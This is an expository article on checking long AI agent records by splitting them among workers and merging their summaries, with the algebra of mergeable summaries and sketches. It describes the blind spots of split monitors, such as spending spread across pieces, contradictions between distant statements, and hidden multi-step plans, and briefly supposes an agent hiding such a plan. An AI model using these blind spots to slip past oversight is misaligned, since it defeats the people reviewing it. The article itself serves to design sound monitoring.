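# Which oversight tasks can be split into parts and merged without losing the answer

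## What recursive decomposition asks of a task

Recursive decomposition is a way to handle a task that is too big for any one person or program. Someone splits the task into parts, keeps splitting any that are still too big, hands out the smallest parts, and combines the partial answers into a full one. Census offices count national populations this way. Over the past decade, AI safety researchers have proposed using it to oversee AI systems whose work has become too much for the people responsible for checking it.

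Some of that work is too hard to judge. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy or securing a large computer network, where no single person can take in enough to tell whether an AI system acted well. Length is also a problem. An AI agent, which is a model that uses tools and acts over many steps, leaves a record of what it did. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines one such record, from an agent assigned to write a machine-learning paper. The agent called tools 554 times, launched 79 sub-agents and received 57 messages from a human operator. The run came to 13 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one), 89% of them in the sub-agents' work. Other agents run for days or weeks and generate billions of tokens.

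Watching agents live does not help much. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that agents produce intermediate steps faster than users can meaningfully review them, and that users who must approve step after step stop paying attention. The records are also unlikely to get shorter. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models keep getting better at the tasks that make up AI research, and that the improvement is getting harder to measure.

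Some options take less work than reading everything in pieces. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a practical guide, recommends sampling the transcripts, reading some in full and others only at the start and end. Sampling works well for finding habits but badly for finding single events, because a random one percent of a record has a one percent chance of containing any particular action. Another option is to give the whole record to one model. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?*, found that most of the models they tried got rapidly worse at looking up an entry in a long list once the input passed tens of thousands of tokens. Those models date from 2024 and the limit has surely moved since, but the case for splitting the input holds as long as some limit exists.

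### From amplification to factored evaluation

Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification, a method for training a model on questions that no human can answer alone. A person receives a question, thinks of a few subquestions, puts each one to a copy of the current model, and writes an answer after seeing the replies. The model then trains on the answers that the person and the copies produce as a team. This makes the copies a little better, which makes the team better in the next round. The copies answer at random at first, so the person does all the useful work, but by the end the person mostly coordinates. Paul Christiano had earlier described an idealised version called HCH, a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH", in which a person answers questions with the help of a machine that answers exactly as that person would if they too had the machine. This forms a tree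 in which one person at the top consults copies of themselves, who consult further copies, and so on.

Amplification requires fairly little of a task. The subanswers only have to help *at all*, because a single copy can still learn from a team that does only slightly better. An overseer who will act on a verdict needs more, because a review that beats a single hurried reader may still miss the one action that mattered. The experiments in the 2018 paper also leave open how far human tasks can be decomposed, since they used a hand-coded algorithm to decompose five toy problems, a limitation the paper states explicitly.

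Ought, a research non-profit, set out to study that with people. Its *Factored Cognition* opens with a thought experiment about what you could work out in 15 minutes at a computer if you could delegate up to 100 tasks to copies of yourself. Each copy also has 15 minutes, but runs so fast that its answers come back immediately. If each copy has 100 assistants as well, that adds another 10,000 workers. No worker has more than 15 minutes, so none can learn a new field or absorb a long document. Factored cognition is the general name for doing a hard thinking task as many small tasks, each done by a worker who sees little of the whole.

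At first, Ought's participants used the small tasks to produce answers, such as a list of the nouns in a sentence. In March 2019 Ought switched to factored evaluation, which uses the small tasks to judge existing answers, so a participant would instead pick the better of two proposed lists. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) explains the change. If an expert or a trained model can already give good answers, rebuilding that ability out of 15-minute fragments wastes effort. Producing answers in pieces also required enormous trees of subtasks for any interestingly complex problem. Judgments between two outputs are also useful for training because, unlike demonstrations, they show a model which deviations are worse.

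The remaining reason was that checking is often easier than solving, and Ought's example was sudoku. Sudoku is also easy to check in parts, though Ought may not have chosen it for that reason. 27 people could each check one of the grid's nine rows, nine columns or nine boxes without seeing the rest. If each of them finds the digits 1 to 9, and the grid agrees with the printed clues, the solution is right. The rules guarantee that any mistake shows up in at least one of these checks. There is no such guarantee for a question Ought used in its own work, whether a reviewer likes the album under review. By October 2019, Ought had not yet shown that factored evaluation worked reliably on questions of that kind.

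### Split, work, merge

In all these schemes, something splits the task, workers handle the pieces, and something merges the summaries that workers pass upward. A worker can be a person or a model, and a summary can be a number, a table, a text or a verdict.

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, built a complete system of this type at OpenAI. A fixed procedure cut a novel into chunks, and a version of GPT-3, which could take in only 2,048 tokens at a time, summarised each chunk. The same model then summarised groups of consecutive summaries, repeating this until one summary covered the book. People could judge the model's work at any level by comparing it with the summaries just below, without having read the book. Collecting the same data from people who had read it would have cost more than 50 times as much per item. About 5% of the book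 summaries matched the quality of human ones, but many left out important details or missed the broader context. A chunk from late in a novel makes little sense without knowing the characters, so Wu and colleagues also supplied summaries of earlier passages with each piece. This helped, but it made the pieces less independent.

Anthropic has used a two-level version to look for misuse of its Claude models. In *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe how a model condenses each interaction, which may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a summary of a few hundred. A second pass combines hundreds of these summaries, usually all from one user, into a report on the overall pattern.

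To ask whether such a system works, one needs something to compare it with. Write $x$ for the whole record and $f(x)$ for the verdict that one careful evaluator would reach after reading all of it. The decomposed evaluation cuts $x$ into pieces $x_1, \dots, x_n$, turns each piece into a summary $w(x_i)$, and merges the summaries into a verdict:

$$m(w(x_1), \dots, w(x_n))$$

The evaluation is faithful if this verdict equals $f(x)$, or differs from it by at most a stated amount, for every record it might be given. For a count, the stated amount might be 2%. A yes-or-no verdict cannot be slightly off, so its stated amount has to be a rate of wrong answers.

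The careful evaluator is usually hypothetical, since the work was split because nobody could read all of it. A faithful system can still be wrong, because if a clever lie would fool the careful evaluator, it would fool the system too. Faithfulness means only that splitting the work added little or no error.

That damage can arise at any of the three steps, and Xu and colleagues give a way to keep the sources apart. They look at the share $\rho$ of the ideal score that a divided system retains, and write it as a product:

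$$\rho = \rho_{\text{task}} \times \rho_{\text{agg}} \times \rho_{\text{model}}$$

The first factor is the share of the score that the best available merger could still achieve if every worker did a perfect job within its required reporting format. Any loss here comes from the split. The second factor compares the merger actually in use with the best one, still on perfect summaries, so it measures only the loss from merging. The third measures how much of the score remains when real workers, who make mistakes, replace the perfect ones. Because the factors multiply, a system that keeps 90% of the score at each of the three steps keeps about 73% overall.

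An example from the same paper shows how the split alone can lose the answer. Suppose the task is to find the second smallest number in a long list, which is split into two chunks, (3, 8, 9) and (4, 5, 7). The obvious instruction is for each worker to report the second smallest number in its chunk. The workers correctly report 8 and 5, but the right answer is 4. If the first chunk had been (6, 8, 9), the workers would have sent the same report and the right answer would have been 5, so no merger can reliably find the answer from these reports. Asking each worker for its *two* smallest numbers fixes the problem, because the merger then receives 3, 8, 4 and 5 and can pick out the 4.

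Better workers would not have helped in the first version, since both were already right, which is why the three sources need separate treatment. More capable models reduce worker errors and merge errors, but a loss at the split remains until somebody changes what the workers see or what they may pass upward. For some questions, it is not obvious that any reasonably short summary would be enough. Xu and colleagues call the loss at the split the "silo effect". They also prove that a divided system must beat a single strong model on long enough inputs, assuming that the single model's loss grows faster than in proportion to length and that the divided system's loss per chunk stays under a fixed bound. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, which is reasonable for looking up a fact but much less so for a question whose answer lies in how distant chunks relate to one another.

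If 1,000 workers each err 1% of the time, about ten summaries will be wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 1,000 are right is roughly one in 23,000. This error rate can be tolerable when the verdict averages over the pieces, but not when it depends on every piece being right.

### Some words from algebra

The repaired instruction worked because answers of the form "the two smallest numbers" can be merged repeatedly. Merging two such pairs means keeping the two smallest of their four numbers, which produces another pair of the same kind.

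A merge is associative if its result does not depend on how the pieces are grouped. Flatmates adding up grocery receipts get the same total whichever receipts they add together first. Averaging two numbers at a time is not associative. The average of 10 and 20 is 15, and averaging that with 60 gives 37.5, but averaging 20 and 60 first gives 40, and averaging that with 10 gives 25. If a merge is not associative, the verdict on a record can depend on which summaries are merged first.

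A merge is commutative if order makes no difference, as when two people put coins into one jar. Binding pages into a book is associative but not commutative. Order also matters in an agent's record, because approval given after a payment is not equivalent to approval given before it. A commutative merge can preserve this order only if the summaries include when each event happened.

A merge is idempotent if merging a thing with itself leaves it unchanged. For example, combining two copies of a guest list and removing repeats gives the same list. Adding up receipts is not idempotent, because counting a receipt twice makes the total wrong. The property matters whenever pieces overlap or two workers report the same event.

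A monoid is a set with an associative merge operation and a neutral element, which changes nothing when merged in. For example, a shop's takings form a monoid under addition, and a till that stayed closed all day contributes the neutral element, zero. In a review, a worker returns the neutral element when its piece contains nothing relevant.

Here, a homomorphism is a function whose value on a joined list can be computed from its values on the two parts alone. For example, the word count of a two-volume book is the sum of the volumes' word counts. The number of *different* words in the book can't be computed this way. If each volume uses 5,000 different words, the whole book may use anywhere from 5,000 to 10,000, depending on how many words the volumes share. Similarly, the second smallest item in a joined list can't always be computed from the second smallest item in each part.

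One toy problem from Christiano and colleagues is an example of a homomorphism. The task is to add up a function's values over all strings of six zeros and ones that match a pattern with some positions left open. The decomposition fills the first open position with 0, then with 1, and adds the two results. The paper also discusses choosing between two designs for a city's transit system by looking separately at usefulness, cost and risks. Combining those findings takes value judgments, such as which risks are acceptable, and Christiano and colleagues hope the model will learn these from the person doing the combining. We can write down the merge operation and check it only in the first example.

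### A million actions in a thousand pieces

Suppose an AI agent has run a company's back office for some months. It has answered messages, edited files, ordered supplies and paid invoices, leaving a record of one million actions. A reviewer who spent ten seconds on each action would need almost 2,800 hours, more than a year of full-time work. So the company cuts the record into 1,000 consecutive pieces of 1,000 actions and gives each piece to a different worker, who can review it in under three hours. Each worker sees only their own piece and writes a summary of it. The company then merges the summaries two at a time until one is left, which takes 999 merges in ten rounds.

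The company wants to know five things:

1. How many of the agent's actions broke a rule?
2. Which violation was the worst?
3. Did the agent spend more than its limit of $50,000? No single payment comes anywhere near that sum.
4. Do any two of the agent's statements contradict each other? In piece 12 it might tell a customer that it has deleted her file, and in piece 871 quote from that file to a supplier.
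5. Does the whole amount to a hidden plan? Each step could be ordinary office work taken alone. Sumers and colleagues mention a small case of this: a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website may be testing the page, or may be running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and the single click looks the same either way.

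## Theorems on which functions split and merge without loss

Database designers faced the problem of merging partial answers decades ago. A retailer with sales records on many disks wants totals by region and year, and would rather combine figures from each disk than reread every record. Gray, Chaudhuri and colleagues (1997), in *Data Cube*, divided the functions a retailer might compute into three classes, based on how much information each part of the data must pass up to be merged. They and the researchers who studied the same question for parallel programs wrote about sales figures, weather readings and lists of numbers. None of them applied their results to workers who review an AI agent's record. Doing so is an inference, but a small one when the answer is a count or a total.

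### Distributive, algebraic and holistic functions

Cut a data set $x$ into parts $x_1, \dots, x_n$ that do not overlap. Gray and colleagues call a function $F$ distributive if some function $G$ gives the answer for the whole from the answers for the parts:

$$F(x) = G(F(x_1), \dots, F(x_n))$$

Sums, counts, minimums and maximums qualify. For most of them $G$ is the same function as $F$, so the maximum of a data set is the maximum of its parts' maximums. Counting differs because its partial counts must be added. The company can therefore find how many of its agent's actions broke a rule by adding 1,000 numbers. It can find the worst violation by keeping the higher of two severity scores at every merge, provided all the workers score severity on the same scale.

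A function is algebraic if each part can pass up a fixed number of values, worked out by a function $G$, from which another function $H$ gets the answer:

$$F(x) = H(G(x_1), \dots, G(x_n))$$

Whether the agent exceeded the company's spending limit of 50,000 dollars is a question of this kind. If the agent spent 60 dollars in each of the 1,000 pieces, it spent 60,000 dollars in total, but each worker who is asked whether it went over the limit will correctly answer no for their own piece. The workers have to report amounts, which $H$ can add up and compare with the limit.

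Averages are the standard example. Suppose one worker finds 2 violations in 10 actions, a rate of 20%, and another finds 1 in 90, a rate of about 1.1%. The average of the two rates is 10.6%, but the true rate is 3%, because the agent broke a rule in 3 of 100 actions. The workers can avoid this error by reporting the number of violations and the number of actions instead of the rate. The pairs (2, 10) and (1, 90) then merge to (3, 100), and dividing after the last merge gives the correct rate.

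The problem can remain even when the record is cut into equal pieces. When the company merges its 1,000 summaries two at a time, 125 remain after three rounds, so one of them goes through the next round without a partner. If the merge is a plain average, the actions behind that summary then count for too much. Lenz and Thalheim (2009), in *A Formal Framework of Aggregation for the OLAP-OLTP Model*, warn that carrying a function like this from one level of a report to the next may falsify the result. They also count sixteen ways to define an average when some values are missing. A worker who cannot tell whether an action broke a rule must either leave it out of the total or count it as harmless, and the merged rate means little unless every worker makes the same choice.

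Gray and colleagues call a function holistic if no constant limits the storage needed to describe one part. Their examples are the median, the rank of an item and the most frequent value. Suppose the company wants to know which tool its agent used most. In one piece the agent sent five emails and edited four files, and in another it made five payments and edited four files. File editing is the most used tool overall, with eight uses, although it came first in neither piece. If each worker reports only the most used tool in its piece, file editing is left out. The same can happen when workers report the top two, if there are enough other tools.

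However, whether a function is holistic can depend on the data. If the agent has only 20 tools, a fixed 20 counts per piece are enough to find the one it uses most. Similarly, if severity runs from 1 to 10, ten counts per piece are enough to find the median severity of the violations. The exact median of the agent's payments is much harder to find, since a payment can be almost any amount.

### The homomorphism condition

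Sales figures add up to the same total in any order, but an agent's record has to stay in sequence. Researchers who study parallel programs therefore work with homomorphisms. Write $xy$ for the record $x$ followed by the record $y$. In symbols, the condition on a function $f$ is that there is a merge $\oplus$ such that, for every $x$ and $y$,

$$f(xy) = f(x) \oplus f(y)$$

In *The Third Homomorphism Theorem*, Gibbons (1996) lists the length, sum and smallest element of a list as examples of functions that split and merge without loss. Another example is the first element of a list, for which the merge keeps the left value. For any such function $f$, the merge is associative on the values $f$ can take, because joining lists is associative.

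One of Gibbons's counterexamples is the longest sorted prefix, which is the longest run at the start of a list in which no number is smaller than the one before it. Both [1, 3] and [1, 3, 2] have the longest sorted prefix [1, 3]. Adding a 4 to the end of each list changes the answers to [1, 3, 4] and [1, 3]. A merger who receives [1, 3] from one worker and [4] from another cannot know which answer is correct.

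This reasoning works in general. Gibbons proves that $f$ is a homomorphism exactly when the following holds for all pieces $v$, $w$, $x$ and $y$:

$$\text{if } f(v) = f(x) \text{ and } f(w) = f(y), \text{ then } f(vw) = f(xy)$$

Pieces with equal summaries must be interchangeable in every context. If swapping one for the other inside a longer record changes the answer, no merge exists, because it would have to give two different answers for the same pair of summaries.

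We can prove the converse by storing one sample piece for every summary that can occur. To merge two summaries, we join their sample pieces and evaluate the result from scratch. The samples may differ from the real pieces, but pieces with the same summary are interchangeable, so the answer is correct. This method is impractical for a real review, but it proves that a merge exists.

The test is most useful for showing that a proposed summary cannot work, since one bad pair of pieces rules out every possible merger. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2025) built it and related checks into a tool in *Homomorphism Calculus for User-Defined Aggregations*. They left out the simplest functions they found and ran the tool on 50 that developers had written for Spark and Flink, two systems that process data on many machines at once. Forty-five of the 50 were homomorphisms. The other five were not, and the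 merges developers had written for them either contained bugs or relied on unstated assumptions about the data.

One of the five counts the products a shopper had looked at or put in the cart by the time of checkout. Suppose one machine receives the event of adding a product and the next machine receives the checkout. The second machine has no earlier events to count, so it reports zero. The developer's merge adds zero to zero, but the right answer is one. No other merge could fix this, because the second machine would give the same report if it had received no data. The tool took a median of 0.6 seconds to reject a function.

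A merge can also be hard to write even when one exists. In another of the developers' programs, merging in the result of an empty piece replaced the existing label with a blank. Reviewers could easily make the same mistake, for instance if a worker with nothing to report returns an empty form that overwrites a colleague's entry. The share of 45 in 50 is probably higher than it would be for questions in general, because developers had already chosen these functions to run on systems that require a merge.

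### Reading forwards and backwards

One reader going through a record is often easier to picture than many workers merging summaries. A function runs forwards if a reader who knows only its value so far can update that value after each new action. It runs backwards if a reader can do the same starting at the end and working towards the beginning. The third homomorphism theorem states that any function that runs both forwards and backwards is a homomorphism. Richard Bird conjectured it, and Lambert Meertens proved it in 1989.

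The proof uses the interchangeability test. Suppose that $v$ and $x$ have the same value, and that $w$ and $y$ do too. A backwards reader who has finished $w$ holds the same value as one who has finished $y$. Both then read $v$, so $f(vw) = f(vy)$. A forwards reader who has finished $v$ holds the same value as one who has finished $x$. Both then read $y$, so $f(vy) = f(xy)$. Therefore $f(vw) = f(xy)$, as the test requires.

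The longest sorted prefix of a list can be computed by reading backwards but not forwards, if the reader keeps only the result so far. A backwards reader who meets a new number either puts it at the front of the current run or starts a new run with it. A forwards reader who has read [1, 3, 2] holds only [1, 3], which doesn't show that the run has ended, and would wrongly add a 4 that came next. So a record that one person can review in a single pass with very short notes may still be impossible to divide among workers who take the same notes, because the notes have to work from both ends.

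Gibbons points out that the theorem does not usually give an efficient merge. Someone who sorts a hand of cards by inserting them one at a time can start from either end of the pile, so sorting is a homomorphism. But the merge that comes out of the proof joins two sorted piles and sorts the result again. Deriving the familiar method of repeatedly taking the lower of the two top cards takes further work, using the fact that both piles are already in order. *Parallelizing functional programs by generalization* describes a mechanical way to extract a merge from a forwards and a backwards version of a program. It needs both versions as input, and Chi and Mu (2011), in *Constructing list homomorphisms from proofs*, observe that proving a function runs in both directions is often the hardest part.

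Many agent records branch into the work of sub-agents. *Generalising and dualising the third list-homomorphism theorem* (Mu and Morihata, 2011) extends the result to trees. If a function can process a tree both upwards and downwards, one worker can process a branch while another processes the rest of the tree. By analogy, a company could give a sub-agent's work to a separate reviewer if its question about the record met this condition.

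### Enlarging the summary

When a function fails the test, the workers can pass up more than the answer. In one sense this always works. *Modular Synthesis of Divide-and-Conquer Parallelism for Nested Loops (Extended Version)* (Farzan and Nicolet, 2019) proves that any function computable in a single pass becomes a homomorphism if each worker sends its entire piece along with its answer. The merger then joins the pieces, ignores the partial answers and recomputes the answer from the whole input. The extended function also passes the interchangeability test, because two different pieces never have equal summaries and so there are none to interchange.

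To split a review, a company therefore needs a summary that both merges and stays small. The size limit has to apply to the total length of what a worker sends, perhaps with some allowance for growth, and not just to the number of values, because a single number with enough digits can encode a whole book. Jesus, Baquero and Almeida (2011), in *A Survey of Distributed Data Aggregation Algorithms*, note that in most practical cases the result grows at most with the logarithm of the input. For example, multiplying the number of payments by a thousand adds about three digits to their total.

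Some questions provably require a large summary of each piece, but for others a few numbers beyond each piece's answer are enough. One of Farzan and Nicolet's examples, simplified to a plain list, is to find the largest sum over any stretch that runs to the end of the list, with zero as the answer if every such sum is negative. The lists [-3, 3] and [0, 3] both give 3, but with a 5 in front of each, the answers become 5 and 8. The pieces' answers alone are therefore not enough to compute the merged answer. Keeping each piece's total as well is enough, because the totals, here 0 and 3, make it possible to compute the sum of a stretch that begins in the left piece and runs through the whole of the right one.

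A company might well want to know the largest net amount that its agent paid out over *any* unbroken stretch of activity, counting refunds as negative. Programmers call this the maximum segment sum problem. *Maximum Segment Sum, Monadically* describes it as a classic exercise, in which the obvious method takes time proportional to the cube of the list's length and a clever one takes time proportional to the length itself. To split the work, each worker passes up four numbers. Here they are for the pieces [3, -4, 2] and [5, -1, 6]:

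| | Best stretch | Best from the start | Best to the end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [3, -4, 2] | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| [5, -1, 6] | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Both joined | 12 | 11 | 12 | 11 |

The merger fills in the bottom row without seeing the pieces. The best stretch is in the left piece, in the right piece, or across the cut. The best stretch across the cut joins the best ending on the left to the best beginning on the right, for a total of 2 + 10 = 12. This beats 3 and 10, the best totals within each piece. The best stretch from the start is the larger of 3, if it stops inside the left piece, and 1 + 10 = 11, if it continues into the right. The best stretch to the end is the larger of 10 and 10 + 2 = 12. The merger needs these last two figures only because the joined piece may have to merge again with its neighbours.

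Wang and colleagues show how to check a merge like this without considering whole records. The merge is correct for records of any length if two conditions hold. First, merging with an empty piece on the right changes nothing. Second, for the summaries of any two neighbouring pieces, adding any further action to the right-hand summary and then merging gives the same result as merging first and then adding the action.

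Farzan and Nicolet also give a question that can't be split and merged without loss, whatever fixed number of extra values each worker records. The task is to count the self-contained lines in a long, multi-line mathematical expression. A line is self-contained if its own brackets match and every bracket before it is already matched. One reader who starts at the top can keep track of the number of open brackets and the count so far. A worker who starts in the middle doesn't know how many brackets were open at the start of the piece. A line with matching brackets that follows three unmatched closing brackets is self-contained only if exactly three were open at the start. The worker would need a separate count for each possible starting number, and there is no limit to how many brackets might be open. The same difficulty arises in counting the days on which an agent closed every support ticket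 it opened, with none left over from before.

### Rules about order

The worker in the middle of that expression lacks information about what came before. If there are only a few possibilities, the worker can cover all of them. This makes it possible to check many rules about order in pieces.

Suppose the company forbids its agent to send outside messages after reading a secret until a manager approves. The agent is always in one of three states. It is clear if it has no unapproved secret, restricted if it has read one and is waiting for approval, and broken if it has violated the rule. If one worker's piece shows only the agent reading a secret and the next worker's shows only the agent sending an outside message, both workers would report "no violation", and merging their reports would give the wrong verdict.

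Instead, each worker goes through their piece once for every state the agent might have been in at the start, and reports where it would end up. The summary is a map from starting state to ending state. To merge two maps, look up where the earlier piece leads and feed that state into the later one, which mathematicians call composition:

| Starting state | Reads a secret | Sends a message | Reads, then sends | Sends, then reads |
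|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | restricted | clear | broken | restricted |
| restricted | restricted | broken | broken | broken |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

The agent starts its first day in the "clear" state, so the company finds the verdict by looking up "clear" in the merged map. A map for this rule has three entries, however many actions the piece contains. Because a broken rule stays broken, only two of the entries can vary, so at most nine maps are possible.

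*A Scalable Divide-and-Conquer Parallel Algorithm for Finite State Automata and Its Applications* (Mou and Ficici) uses this idea to simulate finite automata, machines that move between a fixed set of states as they read their input. It treats each input symbol as a function from state to state and combines the functions by composition. *Data-Parallel Finite-State Machines* (Mytkowicz, Musuvathi and Schulte, 2014) likewise follows the transitions from every possible state, so a processor can start in the middle of the input without waiting for the part before it.

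Many rules have this form. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* uses automata to specify exactly the security policies that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a system as it runs. These automata may have infinitely many states, though, and the maps stay small only when there are few states. The number of states can also grow quickly with the details of the rule. If each of ten secrets needs its own approval, there are 1,024 combinations of secrets that might be waiting for approval. The company can avoid this growth here by checking ten separate rules, one per secret, with three states each. A rule that links the secrets might not be as easy to split.

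A summary of this type is also possible with infinitely many states if the maps themselves have a short description. "Double it and add 3" followed by "triple it and add 1" is the same as "multiply by 6 and add 10", so two numbers describe any such chain, however long. *Spool* (Ning, Chabra and Balakrishnan, 2026) applies the matrix version to AI models that answer questions about live video. Some layers in these models mix all past frames into one internal state $S$, so dropping the oldest frames normally means processing the rest again. Spool stores each block of video as a map $S \mapsto SA + B$, where the matrices $A$ and $B$ don't depend on what came before. Composing the maps of the remaining blocks rebuilds the state without another pass through the model. This is exact within each layer, but old frames keep some influence through what earlier layers had already computed from them.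 Spool cut the delay before the first word of an answer, measured at the slow end of the range, by a factor of 6.6 on average compared with the faster of two existing systems.

Composition is exact only if the workers fill in their maps correctly. Experiments are needed to show whether language models can follow states through a long text. A worker also has to review the piece under assumptions that may be false, such as that the agent already had an unapproved secret at the start of the piece. A person may find this harder than reporting what they saw.

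### What commutativity and idempotence buy

Composition is associative but not commutative, as the last two columns of the table above show. The company has to keep its maps in their original order, and it can't merge piece 3 with piece 7 until it has merged in pieces 4 to 6. With a commutative merge, such as adding counts, it can combine summaries as they arrive, without waiting for a slow worker. Jesus and colleagues define their aggregates on unordered collections, and point out that the merge must then be commutative as well as associative. Wang and colleagues leave commutativity out of their definition because someone who adds each day's new data to an existing result always merges in the same order. Using an order-dependent merge in a system that delivers summaries in any order has caused bugs in practice.

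Idempotence helps when neighbouring pieces overlap, as designers often let them so that no worker has to start in the middle of a conversation. If $a$, $o$ and $b$ are the summaries of the left part, the overlap and the right part, an associative and idempotent merge gives

$$(a \oplus o) \oplus (o \oplus b) = a \oplus o \oplus b$$

and the overlap does no harm. Taking the higher of two severity scores works this way. Adding up violations does not, so a violation in the overlap counts twice. Composition can also go wrong. Suppose a piece shows the agent sending an outside message and then reading a secret, which is allowed if it started clear. If the company merges that piece's map twice, the second copy of the message appears to come after the secret, and an innocent agent looks guilty.

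Idempotence alone is not enough when a duplicate can arrive at any point. For example, a merge that keeps the last status received is idempotent, but if the first worker's report arrives again after everyone else's, the old status replaces the current one. A merge that is also commutative can bring the two copies together and absorb one. Jesus and colleagues note that this lets a network resend messages or send them along several routes without changing the result.

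They also show that it is not enough for the *question* to ignore repeats. Writing to the same customer twice doesn't change the number of different customers an agent wrote to, but partial counts still can't be merged, for the same reason that counts of different words in two volumes of a book can't. The workers would have to send lists of names instead. Merging the lists and removing repeats is idempotent, but the lists may become long.

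Conflict-free replicated data types let several devices keep copies of the same data, change them separately and later agree. In the variety that exchanges whole copies, the merge must be associative, commutative and idempotent, because a copy may arrive late, out of order or more than once. Even counting can meet these requirements. In one standard design, each device keeps its own tally in its own slot, and the merge takes the higher number in each slot, so receiving the same tally twice changes nothing. The company could use one slot for each of its 1,000 pieces, so that resending a worker's report wouldn't inflate the number of violations. A violation that falls in two overlapping pieces would still be counted twice.

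## Theorems on approximate merging with sketches

Some questions need a large summary only because they ask for an exact answer. No short summary of each piece is enough to find the exact median of an agent's payments. But a company that wants to know the typical payment size will hardly mind getting the 501,000th largest of a million payments instead of the 500,000th. If it accepts a rank error of 0.1% of the number of payments, as in this example, a few thousand numbers per piece are enough, however long the piece is.

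A sketch is a small summary of this kind that answers a question about a large data set with a known error bound. Making a sketch of one piece is easier than merging sketches. A review of 1,000 pieces takes 999 merges, and an error that is harmless in each sketch might grow with every merge until the verdict is too inaccurate to use.

### What "mergeable" means

Agarwal, Cormode and colleagues, in *Mergeable Summaries*, define a property that rules this out. Let $\varepsilon$ be the error that the user allows, usually as a share of the number of items $n$. Write $S(D, \varepsilon)$ for any summary of the data set $D$ that a method may produce within that error. There can be several, because the result may depend on the order in which the method reads the data. The method is mergeable if some algorithm can always take two such summaries and produce a valid summary of both data sets together:

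$$S(D_1, \varepsilon),\ S(D_2, \varepsilon) \;\longrightarrow\; S(D_1 \uplus D_2, \varepsilon)$$

The symbol $\uplus$ means pooling the data and keeping repeats. The output must have the same $\varepsilon$ as the inputs and obey the size limit for any summary of the pooled data. It is therefore a valid input for the next merge, so the limits on $\varepsilon$ and size hold after any number of merges, whatever the shape of the tree. If the method is randomized, the summary must be valid with some fixed probability after any number of merges.

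Many older methods have weaker properties than mergeability. A streaming algorithm, for example, reads the data once, one item at a time, and updates a small summary as it goes. Every mergeable summary also works on a stream, because adding one item is the same as merging with a data set of size one. But a streaming algorithm may have no way to merge two summaries.

Agarwal and colleagues call an intermediate case one-way merging, where a main summary absorbs fresh ones that have not themselves been merged. A company could do this by having one reviewer keep a running summary and add the workers' reports one at a time. Agarwal and colleagues prove that any streaming summary for medians and similar statistics can be merged this way. The reviewer treats each report's approximate data as real, and if the running summary and the reports each have error $\varepsilon/2$, the total error is at most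 $\varepsilon$.

The company loses this guarantee when it merges in a tree, where both inputs may already be merged. For the Greenwald–Khanna summary, the known merge can turn two summaries with error $\varepsilon$ into one with error $2\varepsilon$. Always merging the smaller data set into the larger limits the total error to about $\varepsilon \log_2(\varepsilon n)$, which is ten times $\varepsilon$ for a million events and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1%. A designer who knows this factor in advance can start with summaries ten times as accurate, and so roughly ten times as large. That is harder when an agent launches sub-agents that launch others, because nobody knows the size of the record or the shape of the tree until the run is over.

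### Frequent items

Suppose the company wants to know which customers its agent wrote to most often. Workers could count the messages to every customer and merge their tables by adding the counts, but the tables could be very long. The Misra–Gries summary, from 1982, keeps only $k$ counters, each with a name and a number. When a worker reads a message to a customer who has a counter, the worker adds one to that counter. If the customer has no counter and one is free, the worker assigns it to the customer with a count of 1. If none is free, the worker subtracts one from every counter, frees any that reach zero, and leaves the new message unrecorded.

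To merge two of these summaries, add the counts name by name. If more than $k$ names remain, subtract the $(k+1)$-th largest count from all of them and drop every name that falls to zero or below. Here is a merge with three counters, where the letters stand for customers:

| | a | b | c | d | e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First summary | 6 | 4 | 1 | | |
| Second summary | 2 | | | 5 | 2 |
| Added | 8 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
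| After subtracting 2 | 6 | 2 | dropped | 3 | dropped |

The fourth largest count is 2, so the merged summary is {a:6, d:3, b:2}. If the two inputs were exact, each count is now at most 2 below its true value.

The general bound rests on how much the counters have lost in total. Let $f$ be an item's true count, $\hat f$ its counter (zero if it has none), and $\hat n$ the sum of all the counters. Then

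$$\hat f \;\le\; f \;\le\; \hat f + \frac{n - \hat n}{k+1}$$

For a single worker, this follows from counting cancellations. Each time the counters are full, the worker subtracts one from each of the $k$ counters and ignores one new message. This cancellation removes $k+1$ messages from the tally. The tally is missing $n - \hat n$ messages, so there were $(n - \hat n)/(k+1)$ cancellations, and each one lowered any given customer's count by at most one.

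Now merge two summaries that satisfy the bound, with totals $n_1$ and $n_2$ and counter sums $\hat n_1$ and $\hat n_2$. Adding the counters adds the two possible errors. Subtracting the $(k+1)$-th largest count, $C$, adds at most $C$ more. But the $k+1$ largest counters each fall by the full $C$, so the new counter sum $\hat n_{12}$ is lower than $\hat n_1 + \hat n_2$ by at least $(k+1)C$. The total error is therefore at most

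$$\frac{(n_1 - \hat n_1) + (n_2 - \hat n_2)}{k+1} + \frac{\hat n_1 + \hat n_2 - \hat n_{12}}{k+1} = \frac{n_1 + n_2 - \hat n_{12}}{k+1}$$

This is the original bound for the pooled data. In the example, with exact inputs, the bound is $(20 - 11)/4 = 2.25$ and the actual loss is 2.

The error can't keep growing with each merge, because every unit of error uses up $k+1$ of the $n$ recorded messages. With 999 counters and a million messages, no count can be more than 1,000 too low, after any sequence of merges. The bound is often much tighter. *A High-Performance Algorithm for Identifying Frequent Items in Data Streams* (Anderson, Bevin and colleagues, 2017), which describes a version for industrial use, cites a stronger guarantee for data in which a few items dominate. If 20 customers received 99% of the million messages, this guarantee limits the error to about 10. The same guarantee for merged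 summaries follows from the bound above.

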